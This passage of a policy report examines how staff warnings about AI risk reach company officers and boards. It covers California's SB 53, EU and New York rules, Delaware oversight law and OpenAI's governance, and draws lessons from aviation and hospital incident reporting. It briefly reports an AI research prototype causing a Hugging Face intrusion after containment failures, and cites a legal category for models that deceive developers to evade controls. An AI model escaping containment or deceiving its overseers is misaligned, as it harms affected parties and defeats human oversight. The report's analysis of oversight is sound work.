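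The Risk Reports can also make an alarming result a compliance matter. Anthropic has to include the test results for every model that a report covers, so an employee who knows that it left out an important result can report a breach. But the reports do not cover every internal model. Anthropic would have to include a research prototype like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face if staff used it for large-scale autonomous research, or if the company had already decided that it posed significantly greater risks than earlier models. If the people who saw such a prototype misbehave told nobody, Anthropic would have less reason to decide that it posed those risks.

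## What the law requires to reach officers and directors

Anthropic has promised to tell its board about noncompliance reports, but only in a policy that it can rewrite. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California law that took effect in January 2026, imposes a similar duty by requiring the largest AI developers to share certain staff reports with their officers and directors every quarter. European law protects a wider group of workers but does not guarantee that directors will hear from them. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, stockholders can sue directors who made no effort to learn about serious risks.

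### California's internal channel

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Three months earlier, an expert group working at his request had published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent.

The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it on either of two grounds:

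- They believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.
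- They believe in good faith that the company has broken the act's rules on transparency and safety.

Few findings are serious enough to qualify under the catastrophic-risk ground, but the other ground for reporting is broader. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, so an employee can report that it skipped a test the framework requires without arguing that lives are at risk.

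However, the developer decides what goes into the framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. That document lacks several commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, including one to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. An employee who saw OpenAI break that commitment might have no breach of SB 53 to report.

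The channel is also open only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A tester who looks for dangerous abilities qualifies. Shane Jones, who tested Microsoft's image generator in his free time, probably would not have, and neither would an outside tester such as Nathan Labenz. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but a developer does not have to let them use the new channel.

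### A report filed in April

Suppose a tester at a large developer learns that engineers across the company are using a new model without the risk review that the company's framework requires. She reports it anonymously on April 14, 2026. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response, so she should hear something by May 14.

The company must also share the reports it receives, and its responses, with officers and directors at least once each quarter. The statute does not set a date within the quarter. If the company shared its second-quarter reports on April 10 and an employee reported a problem soon afterward, it could wait until September 30 to share her report. She would have received five monthly updates before any director heard of the problem. Most companies will probably keep to a regular schedule, which would reduce the longest wait to about three months,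 but even that is slow for a model already in use.

The statute is better on what directors receive, because it requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" with them, which most naturally means the reports themselves. A lawyer could argue that a summary is enough, but sending directors the tester's own words would avoid the kind of editing that reportedly softened Google's review of Bard.

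If she writes that the chief scientist ordered engineers to skip the review, the company no longer has to share her report with the chief scientist, but it must still share it with the other officers and directors. The exception does not forbid anyone from showing the report to the chief scientist. The statute also lets the company choose who investigates, so her report could go to a close colleague of the chief scientist.

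If the company learns who she is and fires her on June 1, she can sue. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the firing might frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

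If the law had existed in 2024 and covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him for the alleged leak alone. But his memo went to board members, and the statute does not name directors among the people an employee can safely tell. It lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. A director arguably has authority over every employee, but a nervous employee would want this made explicit in the statute.

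A company that neglects its internal channel faces little risk of a fine. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation for failures such as not publishing a framework, not following it or not reporting an incident, but the clause on fines does not mention the channel, which is in a separate part of the act. An employee could still sue over the neglect, and the state could probably act if the company had described the channel in its framework and then failed to run it.

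### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

There is little public evidence on whether the channel works. The attorney general's first annual summary of employee reports is due on January 1, 2027, but it will cover only reports that reached his office. Companies do not have to publish how many they received internally.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the allegation.

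The Hugging Face intrusion was a bigger test, and the state concluded the law did not require a report. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The threshold for reporting an incident is very high. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. LawAI thought the intrusion might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training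 or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). In November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the intrusion. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him on September 30 as saying his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Investigators could ask whether any covered employee used the internal channel in May or June, and what directors received at the end of the second quarter.

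### European rules

The European Union relies on a voluntary code and a binding directive. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to defining who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. They should assign oversight to a body such as a board committee, and assign other people to manage the risks, monitor that work and provide independent assurance that it is adequate. Each role needs enough staff, money and access to information.

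The code also lists several signs of what it calls a healthy risk culture: leaders set an example, staff can challenge decisions, and people use internal reporting channels and see the company act on their reports. Anonymous surveys can show whether staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Companies should tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and must not retaliate against those who give the authorities well-founded information about severe risks.

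A survey is a useful addition to a hotline because it can reveal fear that a count of reports would miss. But the code does not set a deadline for companies to forward individual reports to directors.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive binds companies through national laws. It has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, under Article 87 of that act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report directly to the authorities, and in some cases to the public, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. If an employer punishes someone after a report, it must show that it had another reason.

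The directive protects a broader group of people than SB 53, but the impartial person or department that handles a report does not have to tell the board. It is also unclear how far the national laws protect someone who works for an American developer in San Francisco, where most of the relevant findings arise. The directive covers breaches of law, so an alarming test result that breaks no rule may fall outside it.

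### New York and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act authorizes the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

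New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final act omits whistleblower protections. Staff in New York would have to rely on the state's general labor law, which protects people who report illegal or dangerous activity but does not require anyone to tell the board. The short deadline could still speed up escalation, because on-call staff would need to tell the lawyers in time for the company to report.

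The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report concerns to regulators, to Congress or inside their company. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but Congress has not passed it. Employees could report a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would not need to show that the company had broken a law. The bill would make retaliation riskier for employers, but would not require them to pass employees' reports on to directors.

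### Delaware's duty of oversight

Delaware's courts developed their rules for directors before AI was a widespread concern. The leading case, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a health care company that had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders argued that the directors should have prevented the fraud. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought the claim was weak, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for getting important information to them.

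The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in 2006. Directors can be liable if they made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored it, including by disregarding warnings known as red flags. In both cases stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job and were not merely careless.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Three people died after Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no rule requiring managers to raise it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It held that Blue Bell's compliance with government food safety rules did not show that its directors were monitoring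 safety, which was critical to a company that made only ice cream.

An AI developer could not safely assume that publishing a framework under SB 53 satisfies this duty. Its directors would also need a regular way to learn whether the framework was working.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers. Stockholders of McDonald's accused its former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring sexual harassment at the company. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their area of responsibility and report red flags upward. By the same reasoning, a head of safety at an AI company who knowingly withheld evidence of a serious danger from the chief executive or the board could be liable. The ruling is of little help if the information never reached the head of safety. Laster later dismissed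 the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem.

### What reached Boeing's board

Of the companies in these cases, Boeing is the most like an AI developer, because its engineers understood a complex product far better than its directors did. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor data led flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Stockholders sued the directors, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled in September 2021 that the main claims could proceed. At that stage she had to take the stockholders' well-supported allegations as true.

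Directors had received plenty of information about the 737 MAX, but mostly about production, costs and competition. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the plane was safe. The board held a call about the crash in late November 2018, but attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors decided to put off their own investigation while regulators carried out theirs.

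Boeing employees could raise safety concerns with managers, but the company had no regular channel for passing those concerns to the board. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 program that exhausted workers and production problems were making him hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

Zurn found that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers had no duty to report on it at set times. She treated the first crash as a red flag that the directors had ignored. She also inferred that they knew their oversight was inadequate, partly because the lead director had publicly described board safety efforts that, according to the complaint, had not happened.

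The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Zurn approved the settlement in early 2022. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsperson program for some employees with safety concerns.

### Why most oversight suits fail

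Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law." The main obstacle is proving bad faith. A board that sets up a committee, meets regularly and asks a few questions has usually done enough to defeat the claim, even if it misses something terrible.

Stockholders also have to describe the board's failure in detail before they can demand evidence in a lawsuit. Boeing's stockholders could do this because they had first used a separate right to inspect company records, which gave them hundreds of thousands of pages. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed that right, in most cases, to formal records such as minutes and board materials, which will rarely mention a warning that stopped at triage.

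Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. Until recently, an AI developer could release a dangerous model without clearly breaking any law. SB 53 gives stockholders a stronger basis for suing, because a developer that violates its own framework now also breaks California law.

OpenAI's directors would be hard to sue for having no oversight system, since they have a safety committee of the kind that Boeing and Blue Bell lacked. Stockholders would probably have to show that the directors received warnings and ignored them.

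### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed more specific duties on OpenAI. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its operating business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In return, the company accepted conditions designed to keep its nonprofit foundation in control. These conditions appear in its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

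The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. They therefore may not weigh the cost of delaying a model for safety reasons, though an ordinary board might fairly do so.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and a contract effectively gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can require more safeguards or stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board and committee meetings. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

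The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee's role is not merely symbolic, but it does not show that the committee hears about problems between releases, such as the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

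Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, becoming its second director who is not on the company's board, though the OpenAI Foundation says he attends the company board's meetings as a non-voting observer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, his appointment met a requirement in the California agreement about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee themselves.

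Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The California agreement offers a solution by requiring the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the employees and access to research it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. The committee's members are part-time, and its powers would be much more useful if it had two or three full-time analysts who could read test results and question the people who produced them.

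### The incentive not to know

If a legal duty begins only when someone knows about a problem, executives have a reason to avoid finding out. A chief executive who reads that a model has evaded its controls may have to notify the state, delay a release or later explain to a court why they did neither. One who never saw the result can truthfully say they did not know. Executives could ask for shorter summaries, or let testers know they should telephone instead of writing, without ordering anyone to hide a result.

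Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact because it had believed the fact was highly probable and had deliberately avoided confirming it. But deliberate avoidance is hard to prove against an executive who was merely busy and incurious.

Some of SB 53's reporting duties depend on what a developer knows. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A company that made no assessments would have no summary to send. However, the law also requires its framework to describe how it assesses those risks, and requires the company to follow that framework. Executives may not be able to delay the 15-day deadline by staying uninformed, because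 courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs. The 15 days could therefore start when an on-call engineer discovers the incident.

Delaware law punishes a board for having no reporting system, but it is much more lenient when the system exists but filters out bad news. If OpenAI's directors never heard about the warnings of May and June 2026, that would help them in court. The McDonald's ruling reduces this problem by exposing officers to liability if they knowingly fail to report a red flag, though an officer whose subordinates didn't report it has the same defense as the directors.

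The EU's code partly avoids the problem because it expects companies to use surveys to find out whether staff are withholding concerns, rather than wait for a report. OpenAI's agreement with California has a more obvious weakness. Kolter is entitled to see what the company's directors see, so that right doesn't help him learn of a finding that executives keep from those directors.

None of the known cases at AI companies involves an executive who avoided a finding because of legal liability. Commercial pressure is enough to explain most of them. The maximum fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law treats as large, and delaying a major model could cost far more. Executives therefore had reasons to avoid bad news before these laws existed, and the laws probably add only a little to those reasons.

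SB 53's quarterly sharing rule is the best safeguard against directors deliberately staying ignorant, because they receive covered employees' reports whether or not they ask for them. It also strengthens Delaware's duty of oversight, because stockholders may be able to obtain reports that are in the board's papers, and directors who did nothing about those reports can't claim they weren't told.

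## Aviation: confidential reporting and just culture

A law requiring a company to pass staff reports to its directors helps only if staff are willing to write them. Aviation regulators have spent 50 years persuading pilots, mechanics and controllers to report problems, including their own mistakes, mainly by offering confidentiality and a limited promise not to punish.

### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately, but that altitude was safe only much closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

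The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 1975 that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. They landed safely and realized afterward how low they had been. *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), published in NASA's newsletter, identifies the airline as United. The January before the incident, United had started a program that let pilots report safety problems anonymously, and it promised not to punish them for what they reported. After the captain reported the descent, United sent all its crews a notice telling them to check the other minimum altitudes on the chart before descending.

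TWA's pilots did not get the notice. Airlines had no accepted way to warn one another, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had no formal system for reporting unsafe flight procedures near airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept such problems to themselves for fear of punishment. United's program had overcome that fear among its own pilots, but the finding hardly spread outside the company.

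### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA announced a national reporting program in the spring of 1975. The agency was poorly placed to receive pilots' reports of their own mistakes, because it can fine pilots and suspend their licenses. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, insisted that the FAA could not receive the information and suggested NASA, according to the pilots' association AOPA. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, fought his own bureaucracy to get strong immunity for people who reported.

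NASA agreed to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA provides much of the money, but NASA pays for the director. NASA (2017) describes this arrangement as a way to keep the system independent.

### How a report moves through the system

In August 2026 NASA published a report from a pilot who had strayed for about a minute into airspace on the California coast where pilots must be in contact with controllers. The pilot admitted losing track of the boundary, and also complained that radio reception south of Carmel had been bad for years, a hazard that somebody else could fix. Pilots are more likely to report a hazard like this if they can safely admit their own mistakes.

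The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an official circular, describes what happens to such a report:

1. Anyone can file one, online or by post. Most come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics.
2. NASA screens it. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.
3. An analyst can contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
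4. NASA removes any other details that could identify the people involved.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends the information to the FAA and others who can act on it.

The receipt matters if the FAA finds out about the mistake in some other way, perhaps from radar. The FAA may not use the report itself against the pilot, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. It can still use other evidence and record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

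- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot can lose the waiver of sanction if a mistake is not ruled "inadvertent". Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's article, describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, upheld a ruling that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. The protection is therefore less certain than it appears on the form, because a pilot cannot always predict how a judge will describe a mistake.

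ASRS also has a narrower purpose than an AI company's hotline. NASA states in its 2017 slides that it is not a whistleblowing system. A mechanic who fitted the wrong part can use it to explain how it happened, but a mechanic whose manager is ordering illegal repairs needs an investigator who can name the manager.

### Report volumes and alerts

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the reporting system usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. It received 2,568 in March 1996 and 8,846 in February 2026, a quieter month than usual. Of the February 2026 reports, 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers, who also have a separate reporting program.

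NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. A recent alert, *ASRS Flightkeys Program Anomalies* (2026), began with one dispatcher's report of a problem in April with the flight-planning software Flightkeys. NASA sent the alert to several FAA offices, the NTSB, pilots' unions and industry groups, whereas United had no comparable mailing list in 1974.

NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and cannot order anyone to fix the problems they describe. It passes them to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. The system therefore helps employees who are afraid to speak up get a finding out of the company, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on it.

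### Airline programs and European law

Many US airlines run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). These also offer confidentiality and some protection from enforcement, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod. Typically a committee with members from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report. The airline can then retrain a crew or change a procedure itself, which NASA cannot do. But the employer is more closely involved, so employees have to trust the committee more than they have to trust NASA.

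The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, makes much of this compulsory. Pilots, engineers, controllers and several other groups must report listed types of events that may pose a significant risk. Aviation companies must also accept voluntary reports of anything else that seems hazardous.

Suppose a mechanic discovers a dangerous maintenance error at noon on March 1. The mechanic has 72 hours, until noon on March 4, to tell the airline. The airline then has another 72 hours, until March 7, to tell the authorities. If its analysis identifies a risk, it must send preliminary results and any planned action within 30 days of the mechanic's report, by April 3, and normally the final results by June 4. Because the regulator hears about the error before the airline has finished analyzing it, a manager cannot hold the report back until the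 analysis looks reassuring.

The regulation protects both the person who files a report and the people named in it. An employer may not penalize them on the basis of what the reporter disclosed, unless the conduct was willful or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Staff can complain to a national body if an employer breaks this rule.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) identified 11 member states that had still not designated the body needed for that last protection. It also warned that in small companies, colleagues could work out who was involved from the circumstances, even with names removed. Some national authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyze them.

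### What just culture means

The EU regulation defines just culture as one in which people are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training," but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations ..." Because the standard depends on the person's experience and training, a new first officer and a captain with 20 years' experience could deserve different responses to the same mistake.

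In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a reporting culture as one in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Such a culture needs confidentiality, protection from discipline as far as practicable, separation between those who collect reports and those who can punish, quick and useful feedback, and an easy way to report. Reason opposed a blanket amnesty, arguing that staff would stop regarding the system as fair if the company excused even reckless colleagues.

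Reason recommended a substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston, for deciding whether someone deserves blame. The test is to imagine someone else with similar training and experience in the same position, seeing only what the first person saw at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the individual is pointless, because the next person in that position is likely to make the same mistake.

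David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who developed just culture for companies and hospitals, sorts conduct into three kinds. Human error is an unintended slip or lapse. At-risk behavior is a choice, such as taking a common shortcut, whose danger the person does not see or wrongly thinks is justified. Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Marx recommends consoling people after an error, coaching them out of at-risk behavior and disciplining them for recklessness.

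### The descent at Dulles as a worked example

The United captain had expected to land on a different runway, so he had to review a new chart in the air. He saw 1,800 feet on the chart's side view and overlooked the 3,400-foot minimum that applied farther out. He also believed the clearance allowed him to descend at once. The table compares his case with two invented variations.

| What the captain does | Marx's category | Suitable response |
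|---|---|---|
| Reviews the chart but overlooks the 3,400-foot minimum (the actual case) | Human error | Console him; make the chart and the clearance clearer |
| Routinely skips part of the chart because controllers usually keep planes clear of the ground | At-risk behavior | Coach him, and find out how many colleagues do the same |
| Sees the 3,400-foot minimum and goes below it to save time | Recklessness | Discipline him |

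The plane follows the same path in all three versions, so the airline could not tell them apart from radar alone. It needs the captain's honest account, which he is unlikely to give if he would be punished in every version. The first two versions are also hard to separate. Pilots told the NTSB that they had grown used to relying on controllers and often did not know exactly where they were relative to the terrain on their charts.

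United came close to running the substitution test when it went over the approach with several of its pilots, all of whom read the chart correctly. Their correct reading seems to be weak evidence against the captain, because they were reviewing the approach after the event, probably on the ground and with time to study the chart, while he had been flying the plane. Six weeks later the TWA crew faced the real conditions, looked at the chart repeatedly and made the same mistake.

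United's check mattered because the airline concluded from its investigation that it did not need to recommend any change to the FAA. A substitution test that leaves out the pressure and confusion of the moment can make a shared problem look like one person's carelessness. Still, not every pilot would have made the same mistake. About half an hour before the TWA crash, another captain received a similar clearance and asked the controller what altitude was safe.

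Reason's test also applies to the controller. Two dissenting NTSB members blamed him for not giving TWA's crew an altitude limit, but they also noted that other controllers had testified that they would have handled the flight similarly. By Reason's test, the main problem was the controllers' shared understanding of the rules, and punishing one of them would not have corrected it.

### Evidence that reports lead to fixes

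NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight. It also says the system contributed to the origins of collision-warning equipment and of training that teaches crews to work together. These claims are plausible, since thousands of firsthand accounts can reveal a pattern that no single crew could see. But NASA runs the system it is crediting, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

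A recent change near Los Angeles shows how hard it is to tell whether confidential reports led to a safety measure. PRISM's *SafetyWire* (2026), a trade newsletter, notes that ASRS contained six reports of near midair collisions at Burbank airport since January 2021. The FAA lowered the traffic pattern at nearby Van Nuys by 200 feet, saw fewer automatic collision alerts in preliminary results, and made the change permanent in January 2026. The pilots' reports may have contributed, but the FAA was also using AI tools to search for crowded airspace, and *SafetyWire* does not say which evidence prompted the change.

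The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The European Commission thought the regulation had probably helped, but it too could not separate that effect from those of other safety measures.

### What report counts cannot measure

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, so the people who file are not a random sample of everyone who encountered a hazard. The waiver probably adds another bias, because a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has a stronger reason to file within 10 days than one who is sure nobody saw it.

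Suppose pilots enter the wrong runway 1,000 times one year and report 5% of the cases, which produces 50 reports. The next year they do it only 600 times but report 10%, which produces 60. Reports have risen by a fifth while errors have fallen by 40%, so anyone who saw only the reports would think the runways had become more dangerous.

Reporting rates do seem to change. The yearly number of reports in the EU's central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, after the new duties took effect. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, attributes the increase in its reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. At the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs an ASAP for smaller operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation could not tell how much of the fall came from safer flying, the season or lower participation (*ASAP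 Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025).

The reports are much better for finding hazards and learning how they arise. One clear account of a misleading chart can justify checking the chart. To learn whether a correction worked, an airline or regulator needs data that do not depend on anyone's willingness to file a report, such as radar tracks or the automatic alerts at Van Nuys.

### Warnings that the FAA received

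The FAA already knew about the confusion that led to the TWA crash. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA wrote to the agency that clearances without a stated altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it sent controllers a notice to guard against misinterpretation, but canceled it the following June. At the hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses said they had not known of any potential misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this testimony and listed the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor.

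United's report had also reached the FAA's tower at Dulles in the autumn of 1974. After speaking to the tower, the airline's representative understood that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles from the airport. They issued TWA's at 44 miles. The NTSB's account does not establish whether the tower had agreed to a change or whether anyone told the controller on duty. United's pilots had used a confidential channel and their warning had reached the right facility, but TWA's clearance was no safer. After the crash, the FAA changed its procedures so that controllers would give altitude limits.

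Even with ASRS, warnings can go unheeded. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB reported that existing records showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Voluntary reports also described such encounters. The FAA had kept the helicopter route open, and pilots' fear of punishment cannot explain that decision, because the evidence was already in the records. Someone with authority over the route needed to be responsible for reviewing those records and either changing the route or explaining why not.

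## Medicine: what incident reporting catches and what it misses

Hospitals, like airlines, ask staff to report mistakes and hazards. Researchers can check how many injuries staff report, because medical records often contain signs of an injury even if nobody filed a report. They read a sample of records, list the injuries that medical care caused, and look for matching reports. In most of these studies, staff had reported only a small share of the injuries.

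### Edmondson's eight hospital units

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, an organizational behavior researcher at Harvard, joined a study of drug errors in hospitals. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper of the same name, explains how she tested this in eight units at two teaching hospitals.

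For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson sent a survey about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

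Edmondson concluded that good teams were more willing to report their errors. The strongest evidence comes from comparing errors by how the investigators found them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with good coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If well-led teams had been more careless, the chart reviewers should have seen a clearer difference too.

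A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad," according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

The study's famous result rests on eight data points. The survey's measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with error rates, 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors a unit made from the errors it detected. Her explanation is probably right for these units, but the study can't establish how large the effect is elsewhere.

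### When a rising count is good news

As with pilots' reports, a rise in hospital incident reports can mean that more patients are being harmed or that staff are more willing to report, and a review of patient records can help show which. If a ward's reports double from one year to the next but reviewers find 10 injuries per 100 patients in both years, care is no worse and staff are reporting more of what they see.

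The number of incidents a hospital reports is a poor measure of its safety. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analyzed 5.9 million reports from a national database in England. Death rates at hospitals with high reporting rates did not differ significantly from those at other hospitals. The regulator was already using reporting rates to assess hospitals, and Howell and colleagues advised against it. A hospital that expects criticism for a high count can lower it by reporting fewer incidents.

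They also compared reporting rates with a national staff survey. Staff filed more reports at hospitals that encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told staff what had changed as a result. They filed fewer at hospitals that punished people involved in incidents. Edmondson would expect all of these links, but they are weak. The strongest, for encouragement, was a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in hospitals' rankings.

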